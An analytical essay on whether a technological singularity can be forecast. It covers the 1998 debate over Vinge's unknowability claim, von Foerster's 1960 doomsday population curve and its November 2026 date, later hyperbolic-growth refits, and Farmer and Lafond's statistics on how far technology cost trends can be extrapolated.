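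If the panel doesn't know the formula, it might try to find the answer by publishing a forecast, estimating how the reaction would change the wait, and publishing the result as its next forecast. Starting from 10 years, it would get 25, then 17.5, then 21.25, and gradually approach 20. If people reacted three times as strongly, so that the wait near 20 years was 50 − 1.5x, a forecast of 20 would still come true. But a panel that started at 18 would go to 23, then 15.5, then 26.75, moving further from 20 with each revision.

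The theorem shows only that a true forecast exists, and the panel needs to know f to find it. Pollsters can learn something about how voters respond to polls because elections happen often, but there has been no series of singularities from which to learn how societies respond to forecasts of them. Grunberg and Modigliani also assumed that the forecaster could make a correct prediction in private, so their result doesn't answer Popper, who denied that this was possible for anything that depends on new knowledge.

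There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose investors decide whether to back a technology by looking at the published probability that it will work by 2040. If that probability is 30 per cent or less, hardly anyone invests and the real chance is 10 per cent. If it is 70 per cent or more, many invest and the real chance is 90 per cent. In between, each extra point in the forecast adds two points to the real chance. Forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 per cent would then all be correct, although publishing 51 instead of 50 would make the real chance 52. If many technologies worked like this, a pessimist who always said 10 and an optimist who always said 90 would both be perfectly calibrated, but nine times as many technologies would succeed under the optimist's forecasts. We can't use calibration to choose between the two forecasters, because the forecast each one publishes partly determines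 the outcome.

If the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no true forecast. Imagine a project with a 60 per cent chance of success, or 20 per cent if the government bans the main line of research, and a government that will impose the ban whenever the published chance exceeds 50 per cent. Any forecast up to 50 makes the real chance 60, and any higher forecast makes it 20, so no published forecast can be right. Uncertainty about whether the government will impose the ban can make a correct forecast possible. If the chance of a ban rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 40 per cent to certainty at 60, a forecast of about 46.7 per cent is correct, because it gives a one-in-three chance of a ban.

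### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge thought that greater minds would make the future unknowable to us even if we could cope with new knowledge and reflexive forecasts. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes one of Vinge's favourite analogies. If we brought Mark Twain to the present in a time machine, we could explain our world to him and he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions have left people in Twain's position, but Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would leave us in the goldfish's.

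In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to examine such claims for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen wrote comments, and several of them directly attacked the claim of unknowability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for three separate claims: that progress will become almost vertical, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. He saw no reason why the third should follow from the other two. He also pointed out that if we couldn't know anything about the world after a singularity, we would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since we couldn't tell which of our actions would help.

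Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand us because it apparently can't grasp abstract ideas at all, not because it is less intelligent by some number of levels. Humans have general language and can describe minds very different from their own, and groups can understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at a wall.

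Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared humans and superhumans to computers that differ in speed and memory. He thought a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman did, given time and data. But if a mind thinks a thousand times faster than we do, we need almost three years to follow one day of its thinking step by step, so we might understand it perfectly and still be too late to predict anything.

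But a forecaster rarely needs to follow every step. In an email discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects predict people fairly well for their own purposes. A butterfly doesn't know why a child with a net is running towards it, but it flees large animals, and that is often enough. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

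His examples are survivors, though. The Rocky Mountain locust, which once formed some of the largest swarms ever seen, died out around 1902, probably because settlers ploughed the river valleys where it bred. Its instincts could not have prepared it for ploughs. Insects that do cope with us owe their instincts to natural selection, which took a great many deaths to produce them, and we can't learn about superintelligence that way.

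### Prediction by exclusion

The physicist Michael Nielsen called an event predictable if we don't have to give every possible outcome the same probability. For example, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 presidential election, but people could give it a very high probability. By this definition, we can predict something about the world after a singularity if we can exclude even a few possibilities. Nielsen looked for such exclusions in physics and computer science.

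Physics provides the most secure limits. According to relativity, a signal that travelled faster than light could carry messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think this impossible. So nothing that leaves the Earth in 2045 will reach the nearest star, a little over four light years away, before 2049, no matter who or what sends it. Nielsen thought researchers would find more limits of this kind. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s.

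Knowing what physical limits rule out is more informative when the predicted growth is faster. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If our energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would take about three centuries to equal the sunlight. If it doubled every year, it would take thirteen years, and waste heat would make the surface unbearably hot before then. Anyone who predicts explosive growth in something that needs energy must therefore predict that within a few years it will slow down, become far more efficient or move into space.

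Nielsen's example from computer science is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve it efficiently in every case. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, but the known proofs don't establish that. Even for ordinary computers, the proof concerns only the worst cases, so a machine might still efficiently solve nearly every example anyone cares about.

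How much skill a forecaster gains by ruling out an outcome depends on the baseline. Suppose four outcomes seem equally likely. A forecaster who gives each 25 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.188, averaged over the four. If physics rules out one and the forecaster gives the others a third each, the score improves to 0.167, a skill of 0.11 relative to the first forecast. But every competent forecaster already knows about the speed of light, and against a baseline that includes it the skill is zero, just as Ben's was when everybody knew that six in ten events would happen.

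Nielsen admitted that constraints like his were arguably not the interesting ones. Knowing the speed of light, for example, doesn't help a 30-year-old decide whether to save for a pension. Nielsen wasn't sure that we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since that is already hard to predict in existing societies.

Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, preferred to speak of a "Concept Horizon" that differs from one observer to another, and thought it a mistake to look for one limit that applies to everybody. Every prediction is an observer's estimate of chosen quantities a certain time ahead. He said the singularity has already arrived for most people, because they find the mixture of people and machines around them bewildering. A large research organisation with good models might predict much further ahead.

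If the limit on prediction varies between observers, we can use forecasts from someone who can predict further ahead than we can. We can check a forecaster's stated probabilities against what happened without understanding her reasoning. That would work for a superhuman forecaster too, at least on questions that resolve soon and often, if the forecaster has no reason to mislead us.

### Bostrom's tracks

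Bostrom made the boldest attempt to predict something about the world after a singularity. He had outlined the idea in *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom 1997), on an email list the year before the symposium. He imagined that every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, each so good at winning and keeping converts that it ends up ruling the world. Its followers then rebuild the cosmos to suit their faith, perhaps filling it with gigantic prayer wheels. We could not predict the details of such a history or which religion would win, but we could predict that it would end in one of two ways.

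He suspected that our own future has this shape, and called the idea the track hypothesis. Better technology and greater intelligence help people get what they want, and people can also reshape their wants to fit their deeper values. If influential agents share only a few deepest values, history has only a few attractors, and once it is heading toward one, it is unlikely to change course. His candidates included the greatest total pleasure, the deepest experiences, the most reproduction, and annihilation, which hardly anyone wants but which could happen anyway.

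At the symposium, Bostrom linked the attractors to the values of the people who build the first superintelligence. He argued that if they make no serious mistake, the machine will permanently hold their values and be powerful enough to impose them. To predict the long run, we then need to predict what those people will value. He conceded that this might still not tell us much. We might know that the machine will maximise pleasure without being able to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine what living there would be like.

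The proposal moves the uncertainty to an earlier date but removes little of it. To know the builders' values, we need to know who the builders are, which is one of the details forecasters find hardest to predict. The proposal also assumes that the builders make no serious mistake. That is a large assumption, since Bostrom himself, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, treated giving a machine the intended values as a difficult and unsolved problem.

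Bostrom gave two examples of what we could predict even without knowing the builders' values. Superintelligence would spread from Earth in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if there were several independent competing agents, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Superintelligence would expand because almost any large ambition requires matter and energy. Even the machine Bostrom imagined, whose only purpose is to turn the universe into park benches, would have to expand. But if a single agent wanted only to keep the Earth pleasant, and could stop anyone else from leaving, there would be no expanding sphere.

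Competition makes the expansion more likely, because only one of the competitors has to want it. But it also undermines the prediction that the world will end up as its builders want it. Agents that spend everything on growth may crowd out agents that spend some of their resources on pleasure or beauty, and the result could be a world that nobody chose. Bostrom raised this possibility in 1997, when he asked whether rivalry between value systems would favour sheer reproduction. The competitors might instead bargain. If they divided the cosmos in tenths among five values, there would be 1,001 possible divisions, which is not a small number of tracks. We therefore need to know whether one agent will dominate or many will compete before we rely on Bostrom's predictions, and his argument doesn't settle that.

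### Vinge's reply

Vinge had expected most critics to doubt that machines could ever equal humans, but noticed that these critics mostly doubted the unknowability instead. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for it. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he would defend only the mild one, "qualitatively less understandable". He had come to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be not much deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He had once suggested that any goal humans can state and objectively check would be attainable after a singularity, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not.

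Vinge also forecast the path to a singularity. He described a future without one, in which the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every very large system collapses under its own complexity. To tell which future was coming, he proposed watching how engineers build their largest systems. He would bet on the collapse if they kept to conventional, deterministic software engineering. If they turned to methods that resembled biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. This sign was vague but well chosen. Fifteen years later, in 2013, neural networks had just risen to prominence, and engineers train them instead of programming them rule by rule.

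Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the milder wording and said that the remaining disagreement was about time. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard for us to imagine, but he asked why Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machine. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when thinking does. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much effect on economic growth. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. When Vinge restated his two points without defending the timing, Hanson gave up in exasperation and said Vinge seemed to mean only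 that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

How far ahead we can predict matters more to a forecaster than whether the future is called "unknowable". Suppose we can foresee as much change as now happens in thirty years. If change became a hundred times faster, the same foresight would cover less than four months, even if the new minds were no harder to understand than our own. The forecast about the nearest star would still hold for its full four years.

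## Growth curves that end on a date

Some forecasters fit a curve to past growth, extend it, and read off the year in which it reaches infinity, without considering what greater minds would be like. That year is the curve's finite-time singularity. Exponential growth doesn't have one, because a quantity that doubles every twenty years becomes enormous but stays finite forever. A curve can reach infinity on a particular date only if it grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

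The best-known forecast of this kind was about the number of people on Earth, and its date has now passed.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food and space, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people are different because they can communicate. People who cooperate are in effect a single team playing against nature, so a large population may be better than a small one at feeding itself and preventing deaths. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore supposed that the growth rate rises with the number of people:

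dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the population, dN/dt is the number of people added per year, and a and k are constants to be estimated from history. If k is 1, a population twice as large adds four times as many people a year. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, K is another constant, and t₀ is the year in which the population becomes infinite.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed copied from one another. They chose the constants that minimized the squared errors and got 2026.87 ± 5.50 years for t₀, 179 billion for K, and 0.990 for k. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Since k is almost 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

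The year came from the data, but the exact day was a joke. Mid-November is 87 per cent of the way through 2026, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which falls on a Friday that year. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the 1960 paper never explains the choice of day. An error of 5.5 years either way covers about 4,000 days. If we treat it as a standard deviation, the named day had about one chance in 5,000 even if the theory was right.

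Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. The paper's subtitle forecasts infinity only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years, and the formula gives absurd results well before its end date. From about May 2025, it requires the population to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy, which was one of the demographers' objections. About eleven hours before the end date, it gives one person for every square metre of land.

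### How long the formula worked

According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was wrong, since by United Nations estimates the population was larger than the formula predicted for more than thirty years.

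| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists several follow-ups, including his own 1987 article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population.

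People disagree about when the forecast went wrong. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), says it was about 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the divergence in the late 1970s. Both dates make sense, because the growth rate fell below the forecast long before the total did. Population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, when the formula implied only 1.6 per cent. By the late 1970s the formula implied 2 per cent, but actual growth was about 1.8 per cent. The population was so far above the curve by then that it didn't fall below it until the mid-1990s, so checking only the total would have revealed the problem fifteen years late.

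### The demographic transition

Demographers call the change that ended this acceleration the demographic transition. Better food, sanitation and medicine first reduce deaths, especially among children. Families keep having as many children as before for a generation or more, so the population grows fast. Then they have fewer, and growth slows. A country with 40 births and 38 deaths a year per 1,000 people grows by 0.2 per cent a year. If deaths fall to 15, it grows by 2.5 per cent, and if births then also fall to 15, it stops growing.

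Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve just as the world was nearing the fastest part of this transition. In their model, a society that gets better at producing food grows larger, and the extra people improve food production further. But as people became richer and healthier, they chose to have fewer children. Contraception, schooling and paid work for women, and city life all contributed. Shortage was probably not the main reason, because fertility fell during decades when food production per person was rising. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, instead suggests that the model's missing factor is a limit on resources.

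Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for roughly this outcome. They had projected a date from the population trend, but they urged people to change the trend. They wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady, and calculated that people would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. According to MacEachern, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too, and because many people alive today are young enough to have children.

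There is little evidence that this was a self-defeating forecast, one whose warning caused growth to slow. Growth peaked only three years after the paper appeared, and the causes of the decline were already at work in many countries. Some people who used the paper also drew quite different conclusions from it. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was an argument for pesticides.

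On the predicted day, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to GeekWeek's *Data zagłady ludzkości wyliczona 66 lat temu* (2026), and the United Nations expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084. Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna to mark the date, as described in Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). In IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), the demographer Peter McDonald said that fertility was difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead, whereas the 1960 forecast looked 66 years ahead. In Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote a famous book about overpopulation, had both been right about the past and wrong about the future.

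### Where the infinity comes from

We can derive the date of infinity for any quantity that feeds its own growth, such as wealth or knowledge. Call it W, measure it so that W = 1 today, and suppose that

dW/dt = rW^(1+ε)

Here r is the present growth rate, and ε says how strongly growth speeds up as W gets bigger. If we collect the terms in W on one side and integrate, we get

(1 − W^(−ε))/ε = rt

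As W goes to infinity, W^(−ε) shrinks to zero and the left side becomes 1/ε. W therefore becomes infinite at

t = 1/(rε)

If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, the curve reaches infinity in 50 years when ε is 1 and in 500 years when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0, growth is exponential and the curve never reaches infinity. When ε is 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. Von Foerster's fit corresponds to an ε of about 1.01.

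Small values of ε are very hard to measure. After 25 years, W has grown to 1.65 if ε is 0, to 1.67 if ε is 0.1, and to 1.63 if ε is −0.1, in which case growth gradually slows. A forecaster whose data are accurate to within 2 per cent couldn't tell these cases apart, although W becomes infinite after 500 years in the second case and never does in the other two. A longer record helps, because the differences build up over many doublings. But for population and wealth, a longer record means relying on guesses about ancient times.

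### Kurzweil and Moravec's equations

Kurzweil met the same difficulty when he tried to derive his curves from first principles. In his exchange with More, he set out equations he had discussed with Hans Moravec in 1999. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the computing in use. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth.

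His data suggested something faster. By his reckoning, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. He explained this by adding that spending on computers was growing exponentially too, so that

dW/dt = ce^(bt)W

where b is the growth rate of spending and c is a constant. He then gave a solution of the form (A^t)^t and called it a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. But (A^t)^t is just A^(t²), and its growth rate only rises in a straight line. The correct solution, starting from W = 1, is

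W = exp[(c/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

The correct solution is a double exponential, as Kurzweil said, but the formula he printed is wrong. The gap between the two becomes large over time. If the growth rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent a year in the first twenty years, it reaches 60 per cent after another twenty under Kurzweil's formula and 80 per cent under the correct solution.

The slip doesn't affect his dates, because he took them from a separate formula, a true double exponential fitted to twentieth-century machines. He used it to calculate that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049. The growth rate on this curve climbs without limit, but computing power is still finite in every year.

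Moravec thought Kurzweil's starting assumption was too pessimistic. If one invention halves the computation that a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip, together they give a fourfold gain. Inventions multiply one another's effects, so ten independent doublings would improve computing about a thousandfold. He proposed that V grows exponentially with knowledge. Leaving out the constants, dW/dt = e^W, and the solution is

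V = −1/t

with t counted from the singularity, so that it is negative beforehand. Computing power is then one divided by the time left, which is von Foerster's curve with k equal to 1. A single change to the link between knowledge and computing power has turned the surge into a wall.

The two men agreed that this went too far, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Moravec tried weaker assumptions and kept finding infinities. He concluded that the border lay somewhere between V = W, which gives exponential growth, and V = W², which gives infinite knowledge in a finite time, but he found the region in between hard to analyse. The calculation with ε narrows that region, because V = W^(1+ε) makes W infinite in a finite time for every positive ε. Logarithms narrow it further. If V is W multiplied by its logarithm, W grows as a double exponential and never becomes infinite, but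 if the logarithm is squared, W becomes infinite in a finite time. As knowledge grows from a thousand units to a million, its percentage growth rate doubles in the first case and quadruples in the second. Nobody knows how to count units of knowledge, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

Kurzweil also derived equations that reach infinity in a finite time. He supposed that spending on computers rises in proportion to knowledge instead of growing on a fixed schedule, which makes total computing power proportional to the square of knowledge. Whether the equations produce a surge or reach infinity therefore depends on whether investors increase spending at a steady rate or in response to each advance, which is an economic question. Kurzweil assumed that the formulas stop short of infinity. Since he and Moravec left the constants out of these versions, the equations don't give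 a calendar date.

### Refitting the curve

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette extended von Foerster's approach from population to economic output and stock-market indices. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Because population growth had already begun to slow, they expected an abrupt change to a new pattern of growth instead of an actual infinity. Their range begins in 2042, ten years after von Foerster's ends. The two groups had studied much of the same history, so at least one of the stated margins of error was far too small.

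A stated error of this kind measures the scatter of the data around the curve, assuming the curve is the right one. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains how loosely the population figures determine the date. Johansen and Sornette also set the singularity in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 and found best values for von Foerster's k of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. A fairly small change in k therefore moves the date by twenty years, and *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit by eye with doomsday in about 2100 and k at 1.17.

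Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns von Foerster's curve into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The points follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and extending that line gives zero in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

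That undermines one of the 1960 paper's most impressive claims. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against their own predicted date of 2027, not against anything that had happened. On Yakovenko's figures, the trend in Elizabeth's time pointed to a date more than a thousand years later. Estimates of ancient population have also changed. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ, while Yakovenko's curve, fitted to newer estimates, gives about 190 million.

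To describe the slowdown since 2000, Yakovenko bends the line so that it just misses zero:

1/N = √[(2030 − t)² + 32²]/C

C is a constant that sets the scale. The population now peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He gives no margin of error for the peak, and the forecast depends heavily on the shape he chose. The formula is symmetrical around 2030, so the population has to fall as steeply as it rose. Over those 32 years, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 1 per cent of the population a year, whereas births now exceed deaths by almost that much. The 8.3 billion people reported in November 2026 are already more than his maximum. (He used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations' in recent years, so on his own data the peak may have survived a little longer.)

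*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits about two million years of estimated world output with a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 900 years when they lived by farming, and in Hanson's fit the doubling time under industry is approaching about six years. When the data are sparse, such a series looks much like smooth acceleration, but it never reaches infinity. Hanson suggested that another step of similar size might come within a century, after which the economy would double in days or weeks. The evidence is weak, as he acknowledged, because he was extrapolating from only two earlier transitions.

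None of these curves allows for chance. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fits a model to world output since 10,000 BCE and includes random shocks whose effects carry forward, so it produces a range of possible futures. In almost all of them output reaches infinity, and the median date is 2047. Most of the historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, whereas only a fifth would in a well-calibrated model. Either the model's ranges are too wide, or historians' reconstructions are smoother than history was. Roodman did not believe that output would really become infinite. When he let the economy use up natural resources in the model, output exploded and then collapsed. He took the good fit as a sign that the human system is unstable, but did not conclude that output must keep rising.

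In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in recent economic statistics. He argued that whether it happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other things. If computing improves by 10 per cent a year and accounts for 5 per cent of spending, while everything else improves by 1 per cent, the economy as a whole improves by 1.45 per cent. If people can use computing in place of other goods, they will spend a larger share of their money on it as it gets cheaper, and the overall rate reaches 5.5 per cent once computing makes up half of all spending. If they can't, its share shrinks and the overall rate sinks towards 1 per cent. Growth would then depend on the slowest-improving parts of the economy, as More had suspected.

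Nordhaus derived several signs we should see if a singularity were approaching, such as accelerating productivity and a growing share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, including the one for productivity growth, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests have an advantage over the long historical fits because he used good data and looked for a mechanism. But they can only show whether the process had begun by the time his data ended, which was before most of the recent spending on AI.

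### Choosing what to plot

At Hanson's 1998 symposium, Alexander Chislenko complained that people always pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy consumption until that slowed too, then expansion into space, and by 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for that one explosion. He remembered working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

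There is good reason to expect this pattern, because many quantities follow an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. The yearly increase is largest halfway up, just before the curve begins to bend, so anyone looking for the most explosive trend of the day will tend to pick one near that point. Von Foerster's paper came out three years before population growth peaked. But we can't use Chislenko's argument to predict when a particular trend will bend, and computers have kept improving for more than a quarter of a century since he made it.

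One can defend these fits while giving up their dates. People who expect the economy to keep growing by 2 or 3 per cent a year are also extending a curve, and from a short record. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be about 400 million times larger after a thousand years. Growth rates have also changed greatly over the long run. Yakovenko estimates that the population once took 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, and that at its fastest growth rate this would have taken 64 years. Steady growth in living memory is therefore not enough reason to dismiss forecasts of much faster growth, including some AI forecasts that use faster-than-exponential curves.

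The history also suggests how the acceleration might restart. More people produced more ideas, which supported more people, until wealth stopped leading to larger families. If machines could do research as well as people, wealth could buy more researchers again, and the feedback that von Foerster described would resume without anyone having more children. The date would then depend on when such machines arrive and what they cost, which can't be worked out from population estimates.

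## How far technology trends can be extrapolated

We have much better records of what manufactured goods cost than of how many people lived in the ancient world. The records cover dozens of technologies, so researchers can check whether a forecasting method works in general or succeeded once by luck. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) examines how wrong a forecaster would have been to assume that each technology's cost would keep falling at its recent rate.

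The two Oxford researchers started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. About three-quarters of those are industrial chemicals and metals, such as polystyrene and aluminium. The rest include transistors, hard disks, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. Costs fell by about 1 per cent a year for carbon black, a pigment, and by about 57 per cent a year for DNA sequencing.

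They tested the method with hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at some past date and then checked against what followed. For each past year, they took the six years of costs up to that point, averaged the five yearly changes, and extended that average up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts with known outcomes.

To predict the size of the errors, they treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

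next year's log cost = this year's log cost + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Using logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. Each step starts from the previous year's cost, so a bad year leaves later costs higher than they would otherwise have been, unless a later shock cancels the first.

### How the error grows

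Suppose the shocks are independent, with standard deviation σ, and we want to forecast τ years ahead from the last m yearly changes. The future shocks add up to a variance of τσ². We also don't know the true value of μ, only an average of m noisy changes, and the variance of that average is σ²/m. Because the forecast multiplies it by τ, the mistake in μ contributes τ²σ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so we can add the two variances:

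variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For solar panels, σ is roughly 0.15. If m and τ are both 20, the bracket is 20 + 20 = 40, and the standard deviation is 0.15 × √40, or 0.95. A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which is 1.86 in logarithms, or a factor of 6.4. For a forecast cost of $1, the range is about 16 cents to $6.40.

Half the variance in this example comes from uncertainty about the true rate. With only five past changes, the bracket would be 100, and four-fifths of it would come from that uncertainty. This is a problem for anyone extrapolating from a short record, as people do with AI trends.

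In the hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlated shocks: a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so the shocks cancel less than independent ones would. (Using yearly average prices can produce some of this correlation by itself.) They corrected for it by adding to each year's shock a fraction θ of the previous year's. At long horizons this multiplies the variance by about

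(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²)

Setting θ at 0.63 nearly doubles the variance and widens the range in the example from a factor of 6.4 to about 12.

They chose that value of θ because it matched the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. When they estimated θ from the individual technologies, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. Still, a single value of θ fitted the errors at nearly all twenty horizons. There was also some evidence that forecasts more than eleven years ahead predicted slightly faster progress than occurred.

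### From costs to dates

To convert an error in cost into an error in date, we divide the error in the logarithm of cost by the amount that logarithm falls each year. If cost falls by 10 per cent a year, its natural logarithm falls by 0.105 a year, so an error of 0.95 in the logarithm corresponds to 9.0 years. If cost falls by 40 per cent a year, the same error corresponds to only 1.9 years. A fast trend gives a narrower range of dates because it passes through the range of plausible costs sooner. A fall by a factor of 6.4 takes less than four years at 40 per cent a year, but almost eighteen at 10 per cent.

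Faster trends tend to be noisier, but that comparison treats fast and slow trends as equally noisy. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. They knew of no reason to expect this, though they suggested that faster improvement might amplify fluctuations, or that investors might be trading risk for return. Putting their estimate into the formula removes most of the fast trend's advantage.

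| Standard error of a date 20 years ahead, from 20 years of data | Cost falls 10% a year | Cost falls 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise for both (σ = 0.15) | 9.0 years | 1.9 years |
| Same noise, with correlated shocks | 12.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Noise typical of each speed | 6.0 years | 5.1 years |
| Noise typical of each speed, with correlated shocks | 8.1 years | 6.8 years |

Transistor costs fell about ten times as fast as geothermal electricity costs, but geothermal costs fell far more steadily. If we ignore correlated shocks, a forecast twenty years ahead has a standard error of about 2.7 years for each technology.

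The date of a fixed improvement is still easier to predict when the trend is fast. A cost falling at 10 per cent a year takes about twenty years to reach an eighth of its present level, with a standard error of six years. At 40 per cent a year it takes about four years, and the standard error is less than two despite the extra noise, mainly because the cost has less time to depart from the trend.

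A standard error also doesn't show how lopsided these dates are. If a slow trend is misjudged, an event can come much later than forecast, but it can't come earlier by nearly as much. In the example with σ at 0.15, the estimated fall of 10 per cent a year could be anything from about 4 to 16 per cent. Even with no further shocks, the cost would then reach an eighth of its present level after 12 years at the fastest rate and 53 at the slowest.

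The date of a singularity, however, may depend more on the threshold than on the trend. Even if costs fall by 40 per cent a year, the conflicting estimates of the brain's computing power at Vinge's 1992 workshop imply dates 32 years apart, a gap several times the standard errors in the table.

### Do trends snap back?

In his exchange with More, Kurzweil claims that the economy "snaps back" after a recession. Statisticians call a series trend-stationary if it returns to the same growth trend after a shock. A random walk with drift does not, because its shocks are permanent, so that model conflicts with Kurzweil's claim.

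A predicted date is much less certain if costs follow a random walk than if they vary around a fixed trend line. Suppose a cost falls by 10 per cent a year, and 0.15 is its typical distance from a fixed trend line instead of the size of a yearly shock. If we fit the line to twenty years of data and extend it for another twenty, the standard error of the date is about two years, compared with nine for the random walk.

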